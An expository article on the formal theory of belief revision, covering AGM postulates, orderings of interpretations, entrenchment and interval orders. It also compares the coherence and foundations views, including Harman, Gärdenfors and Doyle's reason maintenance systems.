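The two supplementary postulates rule out circular preferences, which the basic postulates permit. For example, an agent who learns that it is not raining (¬r) might conclude that Oscar has his hat on (h). If they learn ¬h, they might conclude that it is not raining, and if they learn that exactly one of r and h is true, they might conclude that it is raining and his hat is off. The agent then prefers "dry, hat on" to "dry, hat off", "dry, hat off" to "rain, hat off", and "rain, hat off" to "dry, hat on". If they instead learn ¬(r ∧ h), they must leave at least one of these three possibilities open, even though they reject each of them when choosing between it and one of the others.

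### Why there are 13

In a finite language, a revision function determines its ordering. We can tell how the agent ranks any two interpretations outside [K] from what the agent believes after learning that one of the two obtains. The theorem therefore matches orderings with revision functions one to one.

For K = Cn(r ∧ h), a faithful ranking must put "rain, hat on" at the bottom, but it can order the other three interpretations in any way. Six of the possible orderings have no ties, three have two interpretations tied as more plausible than the third, three have two tied as less plausible than the third, and one has all three tied. This gives 13 rankings, and so 13 revision functions for this K that satisfy all eight postulates.

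With a third basic sentence and a belief set that settles all three, an agent can rank the seven remaining interpretations in 47,293 ways. One of these rankings puts all seven on the same level, which amounts to full meet revision. Choosing the most plausible interpretations therefore guarantees a small change only if the agent ranks some of the remaining interpretations above others.

### Contraction and entrenchment

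Caridroit and colleagues prove the matching theorem for contraction. A contraction function satisfies all eight contraction postulates if and only if faithful orderings yield it by this rule:

[K ÷ φ] = [K] ∪ min([¬φ])

To stop believing φ, the agent adds the most plausible interpretations in which φ is false to the set of interpretations they already considered possible. This is the Harper identity in terms of interpretations, since the beliefs common to K and K * ¬φ are those true in every interpretation in either set. Recovery holds because adding φ back to the agent's beliefs rules out every interpretation that the agent added.

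In a finite language, the models of each remainder are the interpretations in [K] plus one more. Comparing remainders is therefore equivalent to comparing interpretations, so a transitively relational partial meet contraction is a contraction by a faithful ordering.

Entrenchment comes from the same ordering. Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, prove that an entrenchment ranking and an ordering of interpretations yield the same revisions exactly when they meet one condition. For all φ and ψ that are neither tautologies nor contradictions, ψ must be at least as entrenched as φ (φ ≤ ψ) if and only if some interpretation in which φ is false is at least as plausible as every interpretation in which ψ is false. One such sentence is therefore more entrenched than another when its most plausible counterexample is less plausible than the other's.

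With the ranking in which "dry, hat off" has rank 1, the beliefs in K line up as follows:

| Most plausible counterexample | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| rank 1: dry, hat off | r ∧ h, r, h, r ∨ h |
| rank 2: dry, hat on | h → r, r ↔ h |
| rank 3: rain, hat off | r → h |
| none | tautologies |

The entrenchment postulates now follow easily. If φ implies ψ, every counterexample to ψ is also a counterexample to φ, so ψ is at least as entrenched. A conjunction is false wherever either conjunct is false, so it has the rank of its less entrenched conjunct. Sentences outside K have a counterexample at rank 0, and only tautologies have no counterexample at any rank.

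The ordering of interpretations also explains the odd disjunction in the contraction rule, which keeps ψ when φ < φ ∨ ψ. A counterexample to φ ∨ ψ is an interpretation in which both sentences are false. If all such interpretations are more remote than the nearest counterexamples to φ, then ψ is true in all of those nearest counterexamples. The agent admits only these as new possibilities when giving up φ, and so still believes ψ.

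In the sprinkler case, the agent trusted their own eyes about the rain more than a neighbour about the hat. The entrenchment ranking there corresponds to the order "rain, hat on", "rain, hat off", "dry, hat on", "dry, hat off", from most to least plausible. Both sources are right in the first, only the neighbour is wrong in the second, only the agent's eyes are wrong in the third, and both sources are wrong in the last. This order is much easier to judge than whether h → r is more entrenched than h.

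An agent who gives up φ by severe withdrawal admits the whole sphere out to the nearest counterexample, not only the interpretations in which φ is false. When they give up r in the sprinkler case, they admit "dry, hat on" and also "rain, hat off", which is closer, so they lose the neighbour's report about the hat.

### Measuring plausibility by distance

Like an entrenchment ranking, an ordering of interpretations can guide belief change only if it has an independent basis. Caridroit and colleagues illustrate their theorem with Mukesh Dalal's method, which ranks interpretations by their distance from K. This distance is the smallest number of basic sentences on which an interpretation differs from an interpretation in [K]. The resulting ordering is faithful, so revision based on it satisfies all eight postulates.

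In the example, "dry, hat on" and "rain, hat off" each differ from the agent's beliefs in one basic sentence, and "dry, hat off" differs in two. After learning ¬r, the agent therefore still believes that Oscar is wearing his hat.

But this result depends on which sentences count as basic. Suppose the language has no basic sentence for the hat but has m, "Oscar is dressed for the weather", which is equivalent to r ↔ h. The agent's beliefs are then r and m, and the same four situations are available. "Dry, hat off" differs from these beliefs only in r, while "dry, hat on" differs in both r and m. On learning ¬r, the agent now concludes that Oscar has left his hat off. The agent's opinions and the new information are the same in both languages, so Dalal's method is reasonable only if the choice of basic sentences reflects something that matters to the agent.

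### Infinite languages

The proof relies on a sentence that is true in just two interpretations. No such sentence exists when there are infinitely many basic sentences, because any one sentence mentions only finitely many of them, and the rest can be either true or false.

The rule itself can also fail, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) shows with infinitely many basic sentences p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The agent believes p₁. Among interpretations in which p₁ is false, an interpretation is more plausible to them the more basic sentences it makes true, except that those that make infinitely many true come last. If the agent then learns ¬p₁, there is no most plausible interpretation to choose, because for any that makes finitely many basic sentences true, another makes one more true. So min([¬p₁]) is empty, and the agent ends up believing every sentence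 although the input was consistent.

Grove excludes such cases with a limit condition: if φ is true in some interpretation, there must be a smallest sphere containing such an interpretation. The condition requires most plausible interpretations only within sets that some sentence describes, so it still allows some endless sequences of ever more plausible interpretations. With this condition, Grove's theorem also holds for infinite languages. Every system of spheres around K yields revisions that satisfy the eight postulates, and every revision function that satisfies them comes from such systems.

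*On an Error in Grove's Proof* (Priest and Tanaka, 1997) identifies and repairs a mistake in Grove's published proof of the first half. Grove assumed that the interpretations of K * φ are exactly the φ-interpretations in the smallest sphere that has any. This may not be true in an infinite language. If a single interpretation is removed from the set of all interpretations, the only sentences true in all the remaining ones are still the tautologies, since any other sentence is false in more than one interpretation. The tautologies are also true in the removed interpretation, so the belief set is the same with or without it.

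The simplest repair, which works in classical logic, is to reason about the sets of interpretations until the last step of the proof and then turn to the belief sets. Priest and Tanaka's other repair, which also works for many non-classical logics, requires every sphere to be the set of interpretations of a single sentence. They find this requirement plausible for an agent with finite capacities.

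The mistake does not affect the theorem, but its source affects the one-to-one match between orderings and revision functions. Suppose one agent has two spheres, [K] and the set of all interpretations, and another has those two plus a third between them that contains all interpretations but one. In an infinite language, both agents revise K identically, so how they revise does not determine their orderings, although it would in the rain-and-hat case.

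For first-order logic, Peppas and Williams order models instead of maximal consistent sets, because two different models can make the same sentences true. Revision again satisfies all eight postulates if every consistent sentence has a most plausible model.

### Other logics

The theorem can also fail when the language is too weak. Horn logic, a fragment of propositional logic, allows only rules such as "if p and q, then s", rules with a contradiction as their conclusion, and conjunctions of these. An agent using Horn logic can express r ∧ h and ¬(r ∧ h), but not "exactly one of r and h". Suppose they rank "rain, hat off" and "dry, hat on" as equally plausible, and "dry, hat off" as less plausible than either. On learning ¬(r ∧ h), they should treat only the two tied interpretations as possible, but no set of Horn sentences describes exactly those two. The ordering therefore yields no revision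 function in this language.

Falakh and colleagues also describe a logic in which an agent can have circular preferences without violating any postulate. The agent prefers ω₀ to ω₁, ω₁ to ω₂ and ω₂ to ω₀. For each pair, the language has a sentence true in exactly those two interpretations, but it has no sentence true in exactly the three. Every sentence true in all three is also true in some more plausible interpretation, which the agent selects instead. The agent never has to choose among the three, so the conflict that ¬(r ∧ h) exposed in the rain-and-hat case doesn't arise.

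Their general theorem covers every logic whose consequence operation satisfies inclusion, monotony and iteration. A revision function satisfies the postulates if and only if it comes from orderings that meet the other conditions for faithfulness and, in place of transitivity, two weaker conditions:

- Every consistent input has a most plausible interpretation.
- If ω is among the most plausible interpretations of an input, and ω′ is an interpretation of the same input with ω′ ≤ ω, then ω′ is among the most plausible too.

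The latter is the part of transitivity that the proof of subexpansion used. Falakh and colleagues also show that a transitive ordering always exists if the logic can express the disjunction of any two sentences. The appeal to transitivity is therefore sound for ordinary languages with "or", but it depends on what the agent's language can express as well as on the postulates.

The recovery postulate causes problems for contraction. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, reports a result by Flouris that identifies the logics in which a contraction can satisfy all six basic postulates. Roughly, they are the logics in which, whenever B is a non-trivial part of what the agent believes, another set of beliefs, weaker than the whole, yields the whole when combined with B.

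A language with only two sentences, "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a child", fails this test. An agent who believes both and gives up the claim that she had a child is left with no beliefs. Adding that claim back does not restore the belief that she had a son. Critics of recovery wanted this result, which occurs here because the language lacks the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son".

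According to Wassermann, every logic covered by the general theorem has a contraction that satisfies the other five basic postulates. Such a contraction still exists if we require relevance in place of recovery. Relevance allows an agent to give up a belief only if adding it to some set between the contracted set and K would make that set imply φ. In classical logic, relevance and recovery are equivalent for belief sets. Relevance is therefore the better candidate for a general principle against needless loss, although switching to it does not help a critic of recovery whose language contains "if". Revision needs separate treatment in some of these logics, because an agent cannot use the Levi identity if the language has no sentence for ¬φ.

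### Intervals instead of ranks

Any two interpretations are comparable in all these orderings, and the classical theorem also requires the orderings to be transitive. The agent in the three-composers example could not meet both conditions. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, study what happens when each interpretation has an interval of plausibility instead of a single rank. One interpretation is strictly more plausible than another only if its whole interval lies below the other's. On learning φ, the agent keeps each interpretation in [φ] unless another in [φ] is strictly more plausible.

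Intervals fit the composers well. The agent first believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Suppose that every composer is either French or Italian. On hearing that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, the agent has four options:

| What the agent changes | Interval |
|---|---|
| Bizet's nationality | 1 to 1 |
| Verdi's nationality | 1 to 2 |
| Bizet's and Satie's | 2 to 2 |
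| Verdi's and Satie's | 3 to 3 |

Changing only Bizet's nationality is strictly better than either option that also changes Satie's. The intervals for changing Verdi's nationality and changing Bizet's overlap, so the agent rules out neither option and still believes that Satie is French. If the agent hears both reports together, all three composers must be compatriots, so the options are to change Verdi's nationality or to change both Bizet's and Satie's. The intervals for these options overlap at 2, so the agent suspends judgement about Satie, as Stalnaker thought they reasonably could.

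This violates subexpansion. It does not violate vacuity, because the agent's original beliefs lie below all four intervals. But suppose the agent keeps these intervals after the first report and moves everything that report excluded further away. The second report is then compatible with what the agent believes, but on hearing it they again reopen the possibility that all three are Italian, which violates vacuity, as in Lin's version of the story.

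Booth and Varzinczak prove that the other six AGM postulates survive. The revision functions that come from interval orders are exactly those that satisfy closure, success, inclusion, extensionality, consistency and three further conditions:

- Revising by a tautology leaves K unchanged.
- The condition Or, which does the work of superexpansion: (K * φ) ∩ (K * ψ) ⊆ K * (φ ∨ ψ).
- Whatever belongs to K * (φ ∨ ψ) belongs to K * φ or to K * ψ.

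An agent can satisfy vacuity again, without returning to single ranks, by making every interpretation in [K] strictly more plausible than every one outside it. Subexpansion can still fail, as it did in the composers example when the agent heard both reports together, because it also requires precise comparisons among the interpretations outside [K].

Lindström and Rabinowicz also generalise Grove's spheres, but they make revision a relation, so a belief set can have several equally reasonable revisions by the same sentence. An agent who cannot compare two options may then adopt either, whereas an agent with overlapping intervals would keep only what the two options have in common.

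Booth and Varzinczak go further and let an interval end before it begins. An interpretation with such an interval is not at least as plausible as itself, so an input can leave the agent with no acceptable interpretation. In their example, adapted from Fermé, an agent hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. The agent can accept the sentence, which sacrifices consistency for a while, or put it aside, which sacrifices success. If the agent then learns that the King visited a local school that day, they may accept both sentences.

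Even ordinary intervals require the agent to make some comparisons across unrelated subjects. If a is strictly more plausible than b, and c is strictly more plausible than d, then a must be strictly more plausible than d, or c must be strictly more plausible than b. Suppose someone would rather be wrong about Bizet than about both Bizet and Satie, and would rather be wrong about Monet than about both Monet and Degas. An interval order requires them also to prefer being wrong about Bizet to being wrong about both painters, or to prefer being wrong about Monet to being wrong about both composers. Preferring to lose part of a group of beliefs rather than all of it gives them no basis for either comparison.

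## The coherence view: beliefs need no recorded reasons

Remainders, entrenchment rankings and orderings of interpretations all determine which beliefs an agent gives up, but none of them records why the agent believes anything. On the foundations approach this is a serious omission, since an agent who does not know what justified their beliefs cannot tell which ones have lost their justification. The coherence approach does not require agents to keep such a record. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people have no general duty to keep track of their reasons, and Gärdenfors defended the AGM model on similar grounds in *The Dynamics of Belief Systems* (1990).

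### Harman on forgotten reasons

Most people believe that Paris is in France but could not say who told them. Harman finds it implausible that they should give up this belief, along with most of what they learned at school, just because they no longer have the reason that first persuaded them. In a review of *Change in View*, Feldman (1989) summarises Harman's argument that people generally cannot remember their original justifications and should not try to, because doing so would clutter their minds with unneeded information.

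Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, quotes Harman as saying that the foundations approach would require people to store "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises", along with many intermediate steps. Because memory is limited, Harman wants people to save it for things that matter.

On Harman's own theory, simply holding a belief gives someone some justification for continuing to hold it. They should give it up if they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good, but not just because they can't recall any. Suppose the agent who believes that it is raining finds a week-old weather report on the table. If they remember that this report convinced them, they should stop believing r. If they have forgotten where the belief came from, Harman lets them keep it. On the foundations approach, as Harman describes it, the forgetful agent should have given up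 r before finding the report.

Feldman objects that this contrast leaves out an obvious third position. Someone who has lost their original justification has often acquired another. Feldman could not remember how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected this one. He had these reasons at the time, and they take up little memory, because a single opinion about how reliable your memory is can support thousands of beliefs. A theory can therefore require reasons without requiring people to abandon most of what they believe.

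Feldman also thinks that Harman's rule permits too much. Suppose someone believes that it will be sunny next Sunday, the day of a family picnic. They have no forecast and no general grounds for trusting such a belief, but they also don't believe that their reasons for it were bad. Harman's rule allows them to keep the belief. Feldman, plausibly, calls it unjustified. His objections don't refute the more modest claim that an agent can be perfectly rational without a record of the particular reasons behind each belief. The Cuomo example supports that claim as well as anything in Harman's work.

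Gärdenfors also argues that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes an agent far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification and the vast majority of their beliefs stay justified without any checking. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) quotes this argument and disputes it. Both Harman and Gärdenfors cite psychological experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited.

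### Why AGM counts as a coherence theory

A belief set does not mark which beliefs are basic and which are derived. Logic cannot distinguish them either because, as Doyle points out, each belief in a logically closed set follows from the others. For example, in K = Cn(r ∧ h), r follows from h and h → r, and h follows from r and r → h.

The postulates do not distinguish the two kinds either. They require the new belief set to be closed and, where possible, consistent. They also limit how far it may depart from the old one, on grounds of informational economy. Doyle bases the consistency requirement on the content of beliefs, since inconsistent beliefs describe no possible world and so are useless.

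*Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (Rott 1999) finds three kinds of coherence in the postulates. Synchronic coherence concerns the beliefs an agent holds at one time, and includes closure and consistency. Diachronic coherence concerns the fit between earlier and later beliefs, which vacuity protects. Dispositional coherence concerns the fit among an agent's responses to different possible inputs, which the supplementary postulates govern. The earlier agent with circular preferences among three interpretations fails only at dispositional coherence, since each of their revisions is consistent and satisfies the basic postulates.

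For Harman, coherence also includes a network of relations among beliefs, especially "relations of implication and explanation". Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, propose that people should balance the amount of change in their view against the gain in explanatory coherence, and try to measure both by counting. In one of their examples, Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that Albert said so because he believes it and wants you to know it. This inference adds two beliefs and only one explanation, yet it is often quite reasonable, so it refutes the simple rule that new beliefs must not outnumber new explanations.

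The example also shows how AGM differs from Harman's theory. The inclusion postulate forbids your inference unless your old beliefs together with Albert's remark already imply its conclusion. They would imply it if you believed beforehand that Albert says such things only when he believes them and wants you to know them. Harman and colleagues consider a weaker background belief about why people normally say things, but reply that many inferences to an explanation are made without such a prior belief. A defender of AGM can say that you first work out the explanation and then revise your beliefs by it. In that case, the search for explanatory coherence happens before AGM applies.

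Harman also rejects closure and strict consistency as rules for people. According to Feldman's summary, believing every consequence of one's beliefs would clutter the mind, and someone without the time or ability to find the source of a contradiction may do better to live with it. The disagreement over closure largely disappears if belief sets represent commitments, as Levi proposes, since nobody has to store a commitment. The disagreement over consistency remains, because one hidden contradiction still commits an agent to every sentence. Harman's view resembles the AGM model mainly in its treatment of reasons, and Hansson, in *Coherentist Contraction*, and Hansson and Olsson (1999), in *Providing foundations for coherentism*, doubt that AGM deserves the label "coherence".

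### Two meanings of conservatism

Defenders of the coherence approach often call it conservative. Doyle points out that they use the word for two different principles:

- **Persistence.** In Harman's formulation, a person may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to".
- **Minimal change.** In Gärdenfors's usage, an agent who changes their beliefs should change no more than necessary.

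Persistence concerns when to give up a belief, and minimal change concerns how much to give up with it. An agent that stops believing r without good reason, but keeps as many of its other beliefs as it can, violates persistence and satisfies minimal change.

The difference matters most for contraction. Gärdenfors introduces contraction with the case of a malfunctioning measuring instrument, where people discover that their reasons for some beliefs are invalid. Harman accepts such a discovery as grounds for giving up a belief, provided that the person remembers relying on the instrument. Doyle's remark that Harman's principle seems to rule contraction out is therefore a little too strong. Doyle presumably makes it because an agent who contracts by φ gives up φ without accepting anything against it.

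But persistence doesn't help the agent with the rest of the contraction. An agent who stops believing r must also give up h or r ↔ h, since together these imply r. The agent has no special reason against either belief, so persistence allows them to keep each one, even though they can't keep both. Minimal change suits the problem better because it applies to whole belief sets. It favours the two remainders, Cn(h) and Cn(r ↔ h), over anything smaller.

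The contraction postulates do not determine when to contract. They apply in the same way whether an agent gives up r because the weather report was old or for an irrelevant reason, such as the day of the week.

The vacuity postulate gives revision a form of persistence that is stricter than Harman's. Suppose that the agent has never considered the date of the weather report and now learns o, "the report is a week old". This is compatible with everything they believe, so vacuity requires them to go on believing r, that it is raining, although the report was their only evidence. To stop believing r, they must perform a separate contraction, which no postulate requires. If they had believed that the report was today's, o would contradict K, and they could give up r in the same revision.

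Harman also has a principle of minimal change, which Harman and colleagues call "conservatism". The version in *Change in View* measures a change by counting the explicit beliefs a person adds and drops. Counting failed earlier to separate the ways of revising K, but there it applied to every sentence in a closed set. If the agent's only explicit beliefs are r and h, dropping r alone is one change, while dropping both and adding r ↔ h is three. Harman's measure therefore favours keeping h, but only because the agent stores h and not r ↔ h as an explicit belief.

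Rott doubts that minimal change is as important to the theory as people usually claim, and calls this a myth that needs dismantling. The postulates support him to some extent, since they permit full meet revision. Doyle, who defends the foundations approach, argues that the approach can accommodate both persistence and minimal change. If he is right, conservatism is not a good reason to choose one approach over the other.

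### Finding reasons in the entrenchment ranking

Gärdenfors's most ambitious argument is that recorded reasons are superfluous. Foundations theorists object that the belief set K is the same whether the agent saw Oscar's hat or inferred it from the rain. Gärdenfors replies that an agent also has an entrenchment ranking, and that one can often tell from the ranking which beliefs depend on which. This reply requires the ranking to be part of the agent's belief state, so a belief state cannot be just a belief set. Rott thinks it debatable whether Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson meant to identify the two.

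In the rain-and-hat case, an agent who gives up r keeps h exactly when r ∨ h is more entrenched than r ∨ ¬h. By the contraction rule, the agent keeps h exactly when r < r ∨ h. Since r is equivalent to the conjunction of r ∨ h and r ∨ ¬h, it has the rank of whichever is less entrenched. So r ranks below r ∨ h exactly when r ∨ ¬h does.

| Ranking | K ÷ r | Does the agent keep h? |
|---|---|---|
| r ∨ ¬h < r ∨ h | Cn(h) | yes |
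| r ∨ h < r ∨ ¬h | Cn(r ↔ h) | no |
| both equally entrenched | Cn(r → h) | no |

In effect, the agent decides whether it is harder to believe that it is dry and Oscar's hat is off, which makes r ∨ h false, or that it is dry and his hat is on, which makes r ∨ ¬h false. In Doyle's account of the argument, r ∨ ¬h is more entrenched if rain is Oscar's only reason to wear his hat, so the agent gives up h along with r. If Oscar wears the hat in dry weather too, r ∨ h is more entrenched and the agent keeps h. Either way, the agent reaches a sensible result without having stored that they believe h because of r.

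This argument confuses Oscar's reasons with the agent's. Suppose Oscar wears his hat only when it rains, and the agent has just seen him wearing it. Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat is still the rain, but the agent's reason for believing h is that they saw it. If the agent then discovers that the weather report was old, they should still believe h. If anything, the hat is now their best evidence of rain. The ranking must therefore follow the agent's evidence and not just Oscar's habits. Once the ranking is in place, the agent can forget the evidence, which is enough for Gärdenfors to reject the demand for permanent records. But the agent could hardly have arrived at the right ranking without considering their reasons at some point.

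### Spohn's definition of a reason

To generalise from the example, Gärdenfors considers a definition of a reason that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1983. Doyle restates it in AGM terms:

φ is a reason for ψ in K if and only if φ and ψ are both in K and φ ∨ ψ ≤ φ.

By the contraction rule, and tautologies aside, φ is therefore a reason for ψ when the agent would lose ψ by giving up φ.

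Spohn's definition can give the right answer. Take an agent who saw that it was raining (r) and inferred that Oscar was wearing his hat (h). Among the possibilities that K rules out, they find "rain, hat off" most plausible, then "dry, hat off", then "dry, hat on". If they give up r, they admit "dry, hat off" as a possibility and so lose h. If they give up h, they admit only "rain, hat off" and keep r. The definition therefore counts r as a reason for h, but not the reverse.

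Exchanging the first two situations makes "dry, hat off" the most plausible alternative to K. An agent who gives up either r or h then admits this situation and loses the other belief too, so each belief is a reason for the other. Of the 13 rankings for K, six make r and h reasons for each other, four make only one of them a reason for the other, and three make neither a reason for the other.

Gärdenfors acknowledges that reasons in this sense can be circular, even across more than two beliefs, as when φ is a reason for ψ, ψ for χ, and χ for φ. The foundations approach requires every chain of reasons to end in beliefs that need no further support, and an agent who follows a circle never reaches one. Coherence theorists can accept such circles, since Harman describes coherent beliefs as mutually supporting. But Gärdenfors wanted to show that the foundations approach has no advantage in supplying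 reasons, and its defenders will not accept circular reasons as a substitute for chains that end in beliefs needing no support.

The definition can also reverse the direction of an inference. The reader of the historical novel believes that Cleopatra had a son (s) and infers that she had a child (s ∨ d). Since (s ∨ d) ∨ s is equivalent to s ∨ d, the definition makes "she had a child" a reason for "she had a son" in every possible ranking. This is not absurd, because learning that someone had a child gives some support to the belief that they had a son, but the reader reasoned in the opposite direction.

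A different difficulty arises when a belief has more than one source. Suppose the agent believes h both because it is raining and because a neighbour reported seeing the hat, and either would be enough. The agent would keep h after giving up either r or the neighbour's report alone. Spohn's definition covers only support that the agent needs in order to keep a belief, so neither counts as a reason for h.

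Gärdenfors hoped that someone would find a better definition of a reason. He concluded that a belief set with an entrenchment ranking can handle most of what both the foundations theorist and the coherence theorist want. It cannot handle all of it, even with a better definition. The two readers of the novel, only one of whom also has the inscription, should respond differently when they stop believing that Cleopatra had a child. But recovery requires the same result for both, so no entrenchment ranking can produce the difference.

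## The foundations view: recorded reasons and belief bases

Recording their reasons is the obvious way to distinguish the two readers of the novel about Cleopatra. A reason maintenance system records reasons in full by storing each inference with its premises. A belief base stores only the beliefs that do not depend on others, and the rest follow from these by logic.

### Nodes, reasons and legal states

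Harman and Gärdenfors both treated Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system as a prime example of the foundations approach. Doyle, who later preferred the name "reason maintenance", gives a simplified definition of how it works.

The program has nodes and reasons. A node stands for a piece of information, such as a belief. It is "in" if the agent currently believes it and "out" if not. A reason has the form (in-list, out-list, consequent), where the lists are sets of nodes and the consequent is a single node. When every node in the in-list is in and every node in the out-list is out, the reason applies and the agent must believe the consequent.

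Suppose the agent believes that it is raining (r) because of a weather report (w), and infers from the rain that Oscar is wearing his hat (h). Let o be "the report is a week old". The agent has three reasons:

| Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ({}, {}, w) | Believe that there is a report of rain. |
| ({w}, {o}, r) | Given the report, believe that it is raining, unless the report is a week old. |
| ({r}, {}, h) | Given the rain, believe that Oscar is wearing his hat. |

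The agent believes w, r and h. They then notice the date and add the reason ({}, {}, o), so they come to believe o. The reason for r no longer applies, and the reason for h depends on r, so the agent now believes only w and o. If the agent had also seen Oscar in his hat, they would have the further reason ({}, {}, h) and would still believe h.

Under Vacuity, an AGM agent who had no opinion about the date cannot respond in this way. Doyle's agent gives up r because the out-list specifies which discovery would defeat the inference.

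A state of the system is legal if it meets two conditions:

- The agent believes the consequent of every reason that applies.
- Every node that is in has a non-circular argument. This is a finite series of steps ending in that node, where each step uses a reason whose in-list nodes all appear earlier and whose out-list nodes are all out.

The reader with the inscription shows why the second condition is necessary. This reader believes that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d) because a book reports it, but this reason fails if the book is a novel. From either s or d they infer that she had a child (c), and the inscription gives them a reason to infer s and d from c. When they learn that the book is a novel, they can still infer s from c and c from s. If they kept all three beliefs, every reason would be satisfied, but the beliefs would have no support except each other. The second condition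 excludes this state, so the reader gives up s, d and c.

If a reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child, the reader with the inscription regains c and, because of the inscription, s and d as well. The reader without it regains only c. Each reader ends up with the beliefs they should have, which AGM contraction could not achieve for both.

### No legal state, one, or two

A set of reasons does not always determine what to believe. Doyle illustrates this with three small sets:

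| Reasons | Legal states |
|---|---|
| ({}, {φ}, φ) | none |
| ({}, {}, φ) | φ is in |
| ({}, {φ}, ψ) and ({}, {ψ}, φ) | φ is in and ψ is out, or ψ is in and φ is out |

The reason in the top row applies only when φ is out, so an agent who does not believe φ should believe it, and an agent who does believe φ has no support for it. (Doyle's text also prints φ in this reason's in-list, but by the definition that version has a legal state, in which the agent believes nothing.) The reason in the middle row makes φ a premise. In the bottom row, the agent should believe ψ unless they believe φ, and φ unless they believe ψ. They cannot believe both, because each belief removes the other's support, and they cannot believe neither, because both reasons would then apply.

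An AGM revision function returns a belief set for every input, but Doyle's program can be left with no legal state. *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle 1983) lists this kind of failure as a limitation that some related systems had already corrected.

When there are several legal states, none of them includes another. Suppose N and N′ are legal states for the same set of reasons, and every node in N is also in N′. Any node in N′ has an argument whose out-list nodes are out in N′, so they are also out in the smaller state N. Each step of the argument therefore works in N too, so the node is in N and the two states are the same.

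The agent must therefore choose between states that each contain something the other lacks. Under Doyle's criterion, the program should choose a legal state as close as possible to the agent's current one, meaning that no other legal state changes only some of the same nodes. If the agent already believes φ in the bottom row and learns something unrelated, they should keep believing φ rather than switch to ψ. The actual program only approximates this, because the closest state is hard to compute quickly. The criterion is still a principle of minimal change, so Gärdenfors's kind of conservatism does not separate the two approaches.

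### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

Expansion by φ amounts to adding ({}, {}, φ), and contraction to deleting every reason for φ. This contraction works only for beliefs that have their own node, and even then it can have odd results. If the reader of the novel deletes every reason for "Cleopatra had a child", they delete the rule that infers it from "Cleopatra had a son", and can then believe that she had a son without believing that she had a child. The program does not detect this, because it has no logic beyond its stored reasons. Adding "the book is a novel" is a better way to give up the belief that she had a child.

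Revision requires a separate procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. The program does not represent what its nodes mean, so the user has to label some of them as contradictions. When such a node becomes "in", the procedure traces its reasons back to assumptions, which are beliefs whose reasons have a non-empty out-list.

In the example of the black bird in the trap, suppose the agent holds two of the four database entries as assumptions: that all European swans are white unless somebody has documented an exception, and that the bird comes from Sweden unless the ring on its leg is a forgery. The other two entries, that the bird is a swan and that Sweden is in Europe, are premises, and so is the observation that the bird is black. The four entries imply that the bird is white, which contradicts the observation, so a contradiction node becomes "in".

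The backtracker never removes premises or reasons. It looks for assumptions behind the contradiction that do not depend on further assumptions, and here it finds two. Suppose it chooses the belief about the bird's Swedish origin. It then adds a new reason for "the ring is a forgery", with an in-list containing the generalisation about swans, the two premises and the bird's colour. The belief that the ring is a forgery comes in, so the belief about the bird's origin goes out, and so does the contradiction.

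The new reason applies only while the agent believes that all European swans are white. If somebody later documents a black swan in Europe, the agent loses the reason to suspect a forgery and again believes the bird came from Sweden.

Recorded reasons have reduced the choice from four entries to two, but the agent still has to choose between them. Doyle compares the backtracker's sorting of assumptions to the calculation of an entrenchment ordering. A contradiction that depends on no assumptions stays in place, and Doyle insists that the program does not maintain logical consistency, although it is often described as doing so.

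### Doyle's reply on conservatism

Harman objected that the foundations approach makes people abandon beliefs when they have lost the original reasons. Doyle replies that the absence of any challenge to a belief can itself be a reason for it. When φ first comes in, the system can add this:

({}, {"φ has been directly challenged"}, φ)

The agent then keeps believing φ after the original reason is gone, until something challenges φ. This reproduces Harman's principle of persistence in a system where every belief still has a reason.

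In the case of the week-old weather report, Harman wants an agent who remembers relying on the report to stop believing r, and an agent who has forgotten where r came from to keep believing it. The default reason alone produces the right result for the forgetful agent. For the agent who remembers, discovering the report's age must count as a challenge to r. This requires a further reason linking the report's age to r, which that agent can supply.

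But the default reason also lets the agent keep beliefs they ought to lose. Suppose they inferred h from r, and something then challenges r. Nothing has challenged h, so they keep it, even though r was their only evidence for it. An agent with a default reason for every belief therefore loses the main benefit of recording inferences. They could avoid this by counting the loss of a premise as a challenge, or by restricting the default to beliefs they did not infer.

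Feldman's example of next Sunday's weather causes similar trouble. Someone who believes without evidence that it will be sunny acquires a default reason as soon as they form the belief. Doyle has shown that a system of reasons can express Harman's rule, so a defender of the foundations approach does not have to reject persistence. Harman and Feldman still disagree about whether a lack of challenges is a satisfactory reason.

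### Pollock and Gillies on defeasible arguments

Doyle's out-lists represent a kind of support that logical consequence does not capture. Pollock and Gillies (2000), in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, base a general objection to AGM on such support. They argue that no operation defined only on an agent's beliefs and the logical relations among them can be right, because the agent's beliefs rest on defeasible arguments. A defeasible argument justifies its conclusion unless further, conflicting information defeats it.

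An argument can be defeated in two ways. Suppose an agent concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the wall is not red, such as a trustworthy person's report that it is white. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. If the agent learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall, they no longer have a good reason to think that it is red. But the lamp is not a reason to think that the wall isn't red, because red walls also look red in red light.

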